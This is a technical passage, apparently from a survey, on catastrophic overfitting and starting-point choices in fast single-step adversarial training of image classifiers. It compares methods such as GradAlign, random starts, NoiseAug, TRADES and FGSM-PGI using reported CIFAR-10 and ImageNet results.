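They also swapped perturbations between models. The adversarially trained model had an error rate of 26.6% on single-step perturbations computed on itself and 36.3% on those computed on an ordinary Inception v4. An attacker who knows the model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this reversal is a symptom of gradient masking. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model were also weak against other networks. The ordinary Inception v4 had an error rate of 31.1% on them, compared with 39.2% on perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3. So besides learning to recognise single-step perturbations, the trained model had developed gradients that produced weaker ones.

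As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues added perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, whose gradients training can't corrupt. This helped against attacks transferred from other models, but Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, note that the resulting models remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks by someone who knows their weights.

Vivek and Babu also tracked the decay in a WideResNet trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts, but after 60,000, PGD reached a far higher loss at ε = 8/255. In the finished model, the loss no longer rose steadily with the FGSM step size, unlike in a PGD-trained model. They proposed penalties to preserve behaviour like the PGD-trained model's, including one that keeps the network's outputs on FGSM and multi-step examples close together.

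### The collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the failure epoch by epoch in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. At first FGSM worked well, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% because FGSM now found few perturbations that fooled the network. Someone who measured only accuracy against FGSM would have mistaken the failure for a large improvement.

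The radius matters a lot. FGSM training roughly matched ten-step PGD training up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on SVHN, but collapsed at larger radii. Two-step PGD also collapsed, though at larger radii than FGSM. On ImageNet, FGSM training survived at 2/255 and 4/255. (Random starts and shorter steps can both raise the radius at which the collapse begins.)

### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

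If FGSM is exact when the gradient keeps its direction, a natural diagnostic is to measure how much the direction changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define gradient alignment as

E[cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))], with cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖₂‖b‖₂)

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input and η is a uniformly random point in the box. The average runs over images and over η. An alignment of 1 means that the gradient never turns, and an alignment near 0 means that the gradient at x says almost nothing about the gradient a short distance away. For example, the gradients (4, −1, 0.1) and (3, 2, 0.1) have a cosine of about 0.67. The second coordinate changes sign between them, so the two gradients recommend opposite moves for that pixel.

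In the ResNet-18 run, alignment started at about 0.85 with random weights. It was 0.95 just before the collapse and 0.05 just after. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prove that a very wide network with one convolutional layer and random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5, and usually much closer to 1 at realistic radii. This helps explain why FGSM training works at the beginning.

Shallow networks can collapse too. They produced a collapse at ε = 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small enough to inspect by hand. One filter had become a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. A tiny change to the image then switched many of the ReLU units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting that one filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find a single filter responsible for the collapse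 in deep networks, so they looked for a remedy that acts on the whole model.

That remedy, GradAlign, follows directly from the definition. The ideal cosine is 1, so the training loss gets a penalty for any shortfall:

L(x + δ_FGSM) + λ·E[1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))]

where λ sets the penalty's strength. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so the penalty doesn't push the network towards small gradients, as older gradient penalties do. However, it is expensive. The penalty already contains gradients, so updating the weights means differentiating through a backward pass, and training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. By a count of passes, that is roughly as much computation as five-step PGD.

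With GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at any radius up to 16/255, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. The models had the same clean accuracy as PGD-trained ones but were still less robust, though GradAlign narrowed the gap. GradAlign also did not prevent robust overfitting, a slow decline in test robustness late in training, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat that as a separate problem.

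*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for GradAlign. Training collapsed in all three runs at 16/255 and ended with no robustness to PGD. A difference in training set-up presumably explains the disagreement, so GradAlign is better described as making a collapse less likely than as ruling it out.

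### Abnormal adversarial examples

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies for catastrophic overfitting into randomisation, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. Among the regularisers, GradAlign acts on every image, while another concentrates on those where the search has visibly failed.

On those images the inner loop returns an abnormal adversarial example, one with a lower loss than the clean input, as in the second one-pixel case above. Detecting these examples takes little computation, since it only means comparing the loss before and after the perturbation.

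Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, counted such examples during training and found that their number closely tracked the collapse. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that at ε = 16/255 with a random start, abnormal examples were present in the eighth epoch and training collapsed in the ninth. Lin describes a feedback loop in which fitting these examples further distorts the decision boundary, which in turn produces more of them.

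The regulariser adds a penalty based on the number of abnormal examples and how much the perturbation changes the network's outputs on them. A count alone would give the optimiser no gradient. Lin reports that the regulariser prevents the collapse at 16/255 and adds little training time.

The word "eliminating" in the paper's title is too strong. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduces benchmark results for a variant of this method on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The variant's average accuracy against AutoAttack was 8.74%, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points between runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed.

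### Weight drift

Gradient alignment and abnormal examples describe the loss surface around each image. Pan instead studied what happens to the weights. He retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights and a running average of them every 100 batches.

Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD throughout. When Pan saved checkpoints every 25 batches, the drop spanned 75 batches. Some warning was visible only at this finer scale, where the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop. Images that the model had classified by a narrow margin tended to lose their robustness first.

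Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

w(t) = w̄ + t(w − w̄), for t from 0 to 1

He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths that ended in collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, mostly beyond t = 0.6. Pan concludes that the training loss barely constrains the weights in this direction, so noise in the updates can move them out of the robust region and nothing moves them back.

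In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on the training attack doubled during the collapse, which would normally lower the training loss a good deal. But Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of the target probability over the wrong classes. With ten classes, even a perfect fit to these targets leaves a cross-entropy of about 1.44. A 7.5% change in the total loss can therefore be a much larger percentage change in the part that training can reduce.

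If the averaged weights stay robust, training can return to them. Pan's "guard" replaces the current weights with their running average whenever accuracy against PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. He added it to a single-step method whose extra loss terms keep the clean and adversarial outputs close. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the guard collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy against AutoAttack. None of the four runs with the guard collapsed, and their accuracy averaged 50.45%.

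Only one of those four guarded runs needed a reset, so the average mostly reflects the underlying method. The best evidence for the reset comes from that run's random seed. Training with it ended at 50.61% with the 8-point threshold but at 7.94% with a 10-point threshold, which triggered the reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated. A reset at a fixed epoch, without a detector, gave 49.99%.

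Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, and that his theoretical propositions are informal. He also reports a collapsed run in which accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared, which the guard can't detect. The guard also doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, the method on which he measured the drift. Accuracy there reached only 38.34%, because the average eventually follows the weights. Pan attributes this to a consistent bias in the drift of plain FGSM, which random noise alone wouldn't produce.

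### A trigger in the perturbation

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from tampered training data, such as answering "truck" whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the image. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations come to act as weak triggers for the correct class, and that the collapsed network processes them along a separate pathway from the image. This proposal resembles Kurakin and colleagues' original explanation of label leaking.

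To test whether a shared pattern sustains the collapse, they kept a running average of the FGSM sign patterns for each class and added a loss term that pushes new perturbations away from their class average. At ε = 16/255, single-step training with a random start normally ended with no robustness to PGD. With the extra term, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 finished with 21.00% accuracy against 50-step PGD, and training stayed stable for two architectures on two datasets.

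They also found that collapsed networks contain some weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable, while an ordinary ℓ₂ penalty on all weights did not. The outlier penalty also worked on the related problem of "unlearnable" data, where someone has added a class-specific pattern to every training image so that a network learns the pattern and ignores the content. With patterns of size 6/255, the penalty raised accuracy on clean images from 10.05% to 86.48%. This is decent evidence of a common mechanism, though accuracy reached only 46.57% with patterns of size 8/255. Fine-tuning a collapsed model on clean images for an epoch also restored stable training, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return.

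Some of their results fit the trigger idea poorly. In collapsed models, the perturbations for different classes overlapped completely by their measure, although a trigger that identifies the class should keep them apart. They answer that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation. Their accuracy figures may also have another explanation. One collapsed ResNet-18 scored 39.40% on clean images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and 47.41% on FGSM examples. That gain looks like label leaking, but the model scored 52.36% on images with only the random starting noise added, which contains no information about the label.

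### Forgotten features

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that robust models rely on features shared between classes. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel detector helps to separate both from cats, even though it doesn't distinguish cars from trucks.

Wei and colleagues' measure uses the network's last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of features. For every class, they list how much each feature contributes to that class's score, averaged over adversarial test images of the class. They take the cosine between the lists for each pair of classes and add up the positive values. In ordinary PGD training at 8/255, this total was 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the end, after robust overfitting. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after the collapse. They infer that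 the model has lost almost all of its cross-class features, and they call this an underlying mechanism of catastrophic overfitting.

The evidence for a cause is weak. They compared three checkpoints from single-step training and didn't test whether preserving the shared features would prevent the collapse. They also computed the measure on adversarial images, which a collapsed model gets almost entirely wrong, so the low total could simply result from the lost robustness. Their theorems concern a linear model with an exact inner maximum, where FGSM's particular failure can't occur. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) gives stronger evidence for a cause, reporting that changing how much the network's internal activations differ between clean and adversarial images can induce or reduce the collapse.

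### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Many of these explanations can be true at once. The single-step loss is nearly the same for robust and fragile weights, so the weights can leave the robust region during training. If some of them become large enough to amplify noise, the gradient changes direction sharply within the box, FGSM produces abnormal examples, and the features that supported robustness are no longer useful. Lin's account of "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the weights, which training can disrupt by perturbing the weights, is also consistent with this.

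The accounts conflict over what drives the weights to the collapsed solution. In Pan's account, that solution does not meaningfully improve the training loss. In Lin's feedback loop and the backdoor account, fitting the perturbed examples leads the model there. The bias Pan finds in plain FGSM training is compatible with such an effect, and his label smoothing may hide part of it. Tramèr and colleagues' swapped perturbations are evidence against triggers being the whole explanation, because the single-step examples from their trained model were also easy for networks that had never encountered them.

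It is also unclear how concentrated the damage is. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outlying weights form most of the harmful pathway. Pan restored the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most, by his measure, to their healthy values. Accuracy against PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The outlier penalty covers every convolutional layer, so its success is compatible with damage spread through the whole network. None of these studies restored only the outlying weights, which would be a more direct test.

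## Where the search starts

Plain FGSM computes its gradient at the clean image. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) kept the single step but moved the starting point, and their models resisted multi-step attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 30 epochs, three times per setting, and attacked each trained model with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts.

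| Start | Step | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random point in the box | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point in the box | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point in the box | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

With the step fixed at 8/255, changing the start took the model from no robustness to 42% or 44%. A random start isn't enough by itself, though, since the model in the last row had one and still collapsed. Both failed models collapsed late in training. When Wong and colleagues stopped training early, the zero-start model had 38.86% PGD accuracy and the model with the 16/255 step had 40.38%.

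"Fast is better than free" describes FGSM with a random start as being as effective as PGD training, which is a little generous. Seven-step PGD with the same accelerations reached a higher robust accuracy, 50.69%, though it took 69 minutes instead of 12. But the robustness from FGSM training seems to be real. On MNIST networks small enough for an exact solver, 96.8% of test images were provably safe at radius 0.1 after FGSM training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

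### Free training and the variety explanation

The idea came from "free" adversarial training, an earlier method by Shafahi and colleagues in which the search costs almost nothing. It works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current δ, which is zero when training begins.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for both the weights and δ.
3. Update the weights, move δ by ε·sign(g), and clip δ to the box.
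4. Repeat this m times on the same batch (often eight), then go to the next batch without resetting δ.

Each weight update needs a single backward pass, as in ordinary training, and the method runs for m times fewer epochs to compensate for repeating each batch. However, the perturbations are always slightly out of date. Each weight update uses δ from before the latest step, and the first update on each new batch uses perturbations found for other images. Free training also converges slowly. Wong and colleagues needed 17.4 minutes to reach 45% PGD accuracy with it, about the same as with seven-step PGD, whereas FGSM with a random start took 6.3 minutes.

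Free training uses FGSM steps and starts each new batch from a perturbation made for an unrelated one, yet it doesn't collapse at 8/255. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why that starting point should be good, so they guessed that any nonzero start would work. They suggested that a nonzero start helps by varying the size of the changes. From a zero start, a step of ε changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the model never trains on smaller changes and may not learn to resist them. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations often lay between zero and the edge of the box against a collapsed model, but mostly near the edge against a healthy one.

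But free training is a counterexample. Its perturbations start at zero and change in steps of exactly ε, so a pixel's perturbation moves from zero to −ε or +ε, then either stays there or returns to zero. Unless the valid pixel range limits a step, the perturbations contain only the values −ε, 0 and +ε, which Wong and colleagues blame for the failures.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the variety explanation. They ran ten-step PGD training but moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the box, so the model never trained on a change smaller than ε. The model reached 50.64% PGD accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, and both figures varied by about 0.2 points between runs. Evidently, a model doesn't need to train on smaller changes if the search chooses its corners well.

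### The length of the perturbation

Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate.

With ε = 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a pixel whose gradient is positive starts at a offset between −8 and 8 from its clean value, in units of 1/255, with every offset equally likely. If it starts above −2, which happens 62.5% of the time, the step takes it past 8 and clipping returns it to 8. Otherwise it ends between 2 and 8, again with every value equally likely. The mean square of its final offset is 0.625 × 64 + 0.375 × 28 = 50.5, so the root mean square is 7.1, compared with 8 for FGSM from the clean image.

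For a general step size α between 0 and 2ε, and d pixel values, the same calculation gives Andriushchenko and Flammarion's bound:

E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

The second square root is 6.5/255 at α = ε and 0.888ε, or 7.1/255, at α = 1.25ε. At α = 2ε it is exactly ε, because every pixel ends at an edge. The random start then no longer shortens the perturbation, which fits the 0.00% in the last row of the table.

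The distance that matters is arguably the distance from the random starting point, because the gradient is computed there. With the successful step of 10/255, the root-mean-square move from that point is 7.6/255, still less than with plain FGSM. With the failed step of 16/255, it is 9.2/255, which is more than with plain FGSM.

If length is what matters, a shorter step from the clean image should work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a zero start with a step of 7/255, which reached 45.35% PGD accuracy, compared with 45.60% for a random start with a step of 10/255 and 36.35% for plain FGSM. They used early stopping for all three, so these figures compare the best robustness each method reached, not how reliably it avoids a collapse.

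This result isn't surprising. With a step of 10/255, the random start moves a pixel an average of 6.9/255 in the direction of the gradient. The zero start moves it 7/255, and the overall perturbation is slightly shorter. So if the loss is close to linear, the noise doesn't strengthen the attack.

The same reasoning accounts for the previous-batch start. Suppose the sign of the gradient for a new image matches the old perturbation at half of the pixels, as expected if the images are unrelated. A pixel's perturbation then returns to zero half the time if it is at the edge of the allowed range, and always moves to an edge if it is at zero. In the long run, a third of the pixels have zero perturbation, which gives a root-mean-square length of 6.5/255. A random start with the same 8/255 step gives the same length, and the two starts gave similar robustness (42.37% and 44.01%).

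The MNIST results are harder to explain. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier proposed a randomised FGSM that starts at ±ε/2 at each pixel and takes a step of ε/2. Wong and colleagues compared it with their own version at ε = 0.3, changing the start and the step separately and training ten models for each combination. The lengths below come from the same kind of calculation as above.

| Start | Step | Root-mean-square length | PGD accuracy |
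|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform, −0.30 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Uniform, −0.30 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

The most robust models trained on perturbations at least as long as those used for the other models, so length can't explain these differences. The variety of the perturbations explains them better, because uniform starts spread the changes over a continuous range, while ±0.15 starts allow only a few values. The lengths are approximate because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so clipping to the pixel range blocks about half of the moves. Still, Wong and colleagues' explanation may hold for MNIST even though it fails for CIFAR-10.

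A random start also works only up to a certain radius. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest radius at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the model had no robustness. Longer training can make it fail even at 8/255. In the 110-epoch runs in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 20 and FGSM with a random start around epoch 74. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports results for ten models trained with random starts and a 10/255 step. The best reached 46.30%, but the average was 42.11% because many of the runs failed.

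### Noise wider than the box

A random start has to stay inside the perturbation set, which limits the noise to ε per pixel. NoiseAug, introduced in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), avoids this limit by treating the noisy image as if it were the clean one. It adds uniform noise of up to 3ε to each pixel, takes one FGSM step from the noisy image, and clips the step to ε around that image. N-FGSM is a similar method that typically uses noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, and does not clip the result to the perturbation set.

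Both methods train on images outside the perturbation set, so strictly speaking they no longer solve the inner maximisation. NoiseAug can move a pixel 4ε from its original value. The root-mean-square change is 2ε for NoiseAug and about 1.5ε for N-FGSM, compared with ε for plain FGSM.

These methods don't fail badly, which is evidence against long perturbations being the cause of the collapse. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, NoiseAug reached 21.24% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% for FGSM with a random start and 25.48% for ten-step PGD. At this radius, noise of up to ε gave an average accuracy of 11.48% with a standard deviation of 9.41 points, so some runs had presumably collapsed, while noise of 2ε to 4ε gave steady results between 20% and 21%. Three other ways of varying the training images, which cut out patches or blend images together, all ended at 0.00%.

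Niu and colleagues present this as evidence against the length explanation. It shows that length isn't the only factor, but the two findings are compatible. FGSM's error is roughly ½δᵀHδ, so shortening δ or lowering the curvature, H, reduces it. A random start inside the box shortens δ. Training on very noisy images seems to lower the curvature, since Niu and colleagues found that the gradient's direction changed less near each image, even in a model trained with noise and no attack.

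Adding a random start for the perturbation to NoiseAug, on top of the image noise, lowered PGD accuracy at 16/255 from 29.40% to 25.84% and raised clean accuracy from 59.18% to 66.25%. We would expect this if the extra noise mainly weakens the training attack.

Chen and colleagues give a third account, based on randomised smoothing, a technique from optimisation. Averaging a function over random shifts of its input removes sharp bends, so an optimiser can safely take longer steps. A random start amounts to estimating the gradient of this averaged loss from one sample. They found that the largest eigenvalue of H, a measure of curvature, was generally smaller at randomly perturbed images than at clean ones. Both this account and the length explanation imply that the step must suit the curvature. But the zero start with a 7/255 step does no smoothing and works about as well, so at ε = 8/255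 smoothing is at most one way of getting the benefit.

### When the gradient at the clean input is zero

In the cases so far, the clean image was a poor starting point only because the step from it was too long. With some losses, the search can't move away from the clean image at all.

TRADES trains on the ordinary loss for the clean image plus a penalty for changing the prediction. Its inner loop looks for the δ that maximises

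KL(p, q), where p = softmax(f(x)) and q = softmax(f(x + δ))

Here f gives the network's class scores, softmax turns them into probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. At δ = 0 they are identical, so the clean image is the minimum of the function the search is supposed to maximise, and the gradient at a smooth minimum is zero.

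The formula shows the same thing. The gradient of this divergence with respect to the perturbed scores is q − p, and the gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀ(q − p), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. If the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct, cross-entropy gives (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for the scores, but the divergence gives (0, 0, 0). The sign of zero is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD ever moves. (On a real computer, rounding errors may leave tiny nonzero values, and the sign function would turn them into full-sized steps in arbitrary directions.)

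TRADES fixes this by starting its search at the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual radius. This noise is enough to move the search off the minimum, but far too small to shorten the perturbation or add useful variety.

The first step already improves on a random direction. Near the clean image, the divergence is approximately ½rᵀFr for a small perturbation r, where F is the divergence's matrix of second derivatives, so the gradient is approximately Fr. Multiplying by F stretches r most along the directions in which the prediction changes fastest. For example, if F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a random direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (5.4, 0.8), which is (0.99, 0.15) after rescaling to length 1. Multiplying by F and rescaling again gives roughly (1.00, 0.02).

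Repeating this is called power iteration, and virtual adversarial training uses it to find its perturbations. It starts with a random direction, takes a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient of the divergence there, which gives Fr without building F. It rescales the result and repeats if necessary, often only once, then scales the direction to the full radius. The search doesn't use labels, so it also works on unlabelled images. Because ½rᵀFr is the same for r and −r, the method can't identify which of the two opposite directions is worse for the model once the perturbation is large.

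### Backward smoothing

Chen and colleagues first tried the obvious single-step version of TRADES, with a random start anywhere in the box and one step up the divergence. It reached 46.98% PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.74% for ten-step TRADES. They suspected that input noise within the box changes the network's outputs too little, so they chose the noise in the space of the outputs and worked backwards:

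1. Compute the class scores for the clean image and add a random number between −1 and 1 to each.
2. Starting from the clean image, take one gradient step that brings the network's prediction closer to these altered scores. The result is the new start.
3. From there, take one step that increases the divergence from the clean prediction.

Altering the scores also avoids the zero gradient. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the random numbers are (−1, 1, 0). The altered scores correspond to the prediction (0.29, 0.60, 0.11), so the gradient at the first step points towards a lower probability for the first class and a higher one for the second. This step is in effect one step of an attack that aims at a randomly chosen prediction.

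The search now needs two gradients, so the fair comparison is with two-step TRADES from a random start. Both methods took 164 minutes to train, and PGD accuracy was 52.50% with backward smoothing and 48.78% with two-step TRADES. Ten-step TRADES reached 52.74% but took 482 minutes. On a larger network tested with AutoAttack, backward smoothing was 2.9 points more accurate than two-step TRADES and 2.0 points less accurate than full TRADES.

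Going by the stated settings, both steps have a length of 8/255, so the change to nearly every pixel ends at an edge of the allowed range or close to zero. This is another method that does well with only about three values per pixel, which should not happen if the variety explanation is right.

### Perturbations kept from earlier epochs

Free training starts the search for each image at a perturbation made for an unrelated image. ATTA, a method by Zheng and colleagues, instead starts at the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch. This seems more sensible, because the weights change only moderately in one epoch and the old perturbation may still fool the model.

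If a pixel's old perturbation is at an edge and the new step has length ε, the pixel stays at the edge if the gradient keeps its sign and returns to zero if the sign changes. The result is ε times the average of the old and new signs, so the perturbation is smaller at pixels whose gradients keep changing direction. Training usually crops and flips images at random, so the old perturbation has to go through the same crop and flip to line up with the image.

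Jia and colleagues compared three carried-over starts under the name FGSM-PGI. One uses the previous batch's perturbations and another uses the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch. The third adds momentum over all epochs:

s = sign of the gradient at x + η

m ← 0.3m + s

δ = clip(η + ε·s), and the next epoch's start is η ← clip(η + ε·sign(m))

Here η is the start and δ is the perturbation the model trains on. The momentum version gave the best results, but as printed it is the same method as the previous-epoch start. Each entry of s is +1 or −1, and the old momentum can contribute at most 0.3/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43, so it cannot reverse the newest sign. Therefore sign(m) equals s and the next start is δ, except at pixels where the gradient is exactly zero. The reported advantage of about half a point to one point must come from variation between runs or from code that differs from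 the formulas.

The paper's theoretical argument has a similar problem. It bounds the average length of the perturbation by ε/√d, assuming that the final perturbation stays within a Euclidean distance ε of the start. But a step of ε at every pixel covers a Euclidean distance of ε√d, which is 55 times that limit on CIFAR-10.

FGSM-PGI includes a regulariser that penalises differences between the network's outputs at the start and end of the step. Jia and colleagues tested the random and momentum starts with and without it. Without the regulariser, the most robust checkpoints had 37.07% accuracy against AutoAttack with a random start and 43.99% with the momentum start. With it, the figures were 46.80% and 49.00%. So the regulariser raised accuracy with the random start by almost 10 points, and switching to the momentum start then added only 2.2.

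The carried-over starts may owe even the earlier 7-point lead to a badly chosen step for the random start. In a later comparison, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, report that a random start with an appropriate step size finishes a full 110-epoch run at 42.20%, without collapsing. The momentum start finished at 43.26%. (The comparison's figures for ATTA match those in the 2022 paper for the previous-epoch start, so they aren't an independent measurement.)

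### What the starts cost in memory

Storing a perturbation for each CIFAR-10 training image takes 50,000 × 3,072 numbers, or 614 MB at four bytes each. The momentum version needs twice that, which is still manageable. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so at 224 × 224 pixels the stored perturbations would take around 770 GB. On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues therefore used the previous-batch start, which needs only as much memory as one batch of images. With their regulariser, this start reached 14.33% PGD accuracy at ε = 8/255, whereas a random start without the regulariser collapsed to 0.00%.

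A universal perturbation, a single δ that raises the loss on many images, would need even less memory. The training loop would store only one image's worth of numbers (12 kB for CIFAR-10) and start every search from that δ. Unlike random noise, this starting point tends to raise the loss, but it isn't tailored to the individual image. Free training does something similar with one perturbation for each position in the batch.

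### A network that proposes the start

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, trained a small network to produce the start. Their method, FGSM-SDI, works as follows:

1. Compute the sign of the gradient at the clean image.
2. Feed the image and these signs to the generator, which outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying by ε gives the start.
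3. Take one FGSM step of length ε from there, clip, and train the classifier on the result.
4. After every 20 updates of the classifier, update the generator's weights in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.

The generator has three layers and roughly 80,000 weights, so it uses very little memory. The main added computation is the extra gradient in step 1, so two-step PGD is the natural comparison. The table shows results from the three papers by this group for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at the end of 110 epochs and without the FGSM-PGI regulariser.

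| Method | Gradients per search | Memory kept between batches | Training time | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1 | None | 51 min | 42.20% |
| Previous batch | 1 | 1.6 MB | 51 min | 42.08% |
| Previous epoch | 1 | 614 MB | 51 min | 42.84% |
| Previous epochs with momentum | 1 | 1.2 GB | 51 min | 43.26% |
| Two-step PGD | 2 | None | 77 min | 44.14% |
| Generator | 2 | 0.3 MB | 83 min | 47.91% |

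The four single-gradient starts are within 1.2 points of each other, and variation between runs could account for much of that difference. The generator does considerably better, and both of its inputs are necessary. With the image alone, training collapsed to 0.00%. With the gradient signs alone, the best checkpoint reached 44.26%, about the same as two-step PGD, so a generator given only the gradient signs seems to offer no improvement over an ordinary second step.

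The two-step baseline may be slightly weak. It started from zero perturbation and took steps of ε/2, so a pixel's perturbation could reach ε only if its gradient had the same sign at both steps. However, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used two steps that could move a total of 2.5ε and also got about 44% against AutoAttack, so longer steps probably wouldn't close most of the gap.

### Random starts and restarts in longer searches

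The start matters less in a multi-step search, provided the steps together can move each pixel far enough. The usual ten steps of 2/255 can, but with two steps of 4/255, a pixel's perturbation that starts at −8/255 gets no further than zero. That may be why, as Niu and colleagues note, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got a stronger two-step baseline after removing the random start. In attacks on finished models, zero and random starts gave almost the same result even with seven steps.

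A random start could still be useful in training as a precaution. If every search begins at the clean image, the model can learn to have a misleading gradient at that one point. Varying the starting point makes the search harder to mislead.

Random restarts repeat the whole search from several random points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. This can only improve the result, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of runs. The improvement is usually small for robust models. When Wong and colleagues attacked their ImageNet models with 50-step PGD, going from one start to ten lowered accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43% at ε = 2/255 and from 30.28% to 30.18% at 4/255. For some less thoroughly trained models, accuracy fell by as much as 1.1 percentage points.

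These attacks target finished models, so they are only indirect evidence about training. But two ten-step searches need as many gradients as one twenty-step search, and Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starts end at very similar losses. Extra computation is therefore probably better used for more steps than for more restarts.

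## Choosing the step length along a line

In FGSM, the gradient sets the direction of the step but the experimenter chooses its length, and a small error in that length can ruin a training run. In the random-start runs by Wong and colleagues, a step of 10/255 worked, but steps longer than 11/255 left the model with no robustness. The best length depends on how the loss curves around each image, which changes during training. A line search measures the loss at several lengths along a fixed direction and keeps one of those lengths.

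### A worked example

Suppose that the loss at distance a from the clean image, along the FGSM direction and in units of 1/255, is

L(a) = 1 + 0.4a − 0.06a²

and that the radius is 8. The 0.4 is the slope at the clean image, which a single gradient reveals. The last term comes from curvature, which the gradient at the clean image doesn't reveal.

| Length a | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
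| Loss | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.24 | 0.36 |

FGSM takes the full step to a = 8 and returns a loss of 0.36, below the clean loss of 1. A line search over the five lengths in the table picks a = 4, with a loss of 1.64. The maximum on this line is 1.67, at a = 3.33, so the coarse grid comes within 0.03 of it.

Backtracking usually needs fewer tests. It starts at the longest length and shortens it by a fixed factor until the loss has risen enough:

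L(a) ≥ L(0) + c·a·s

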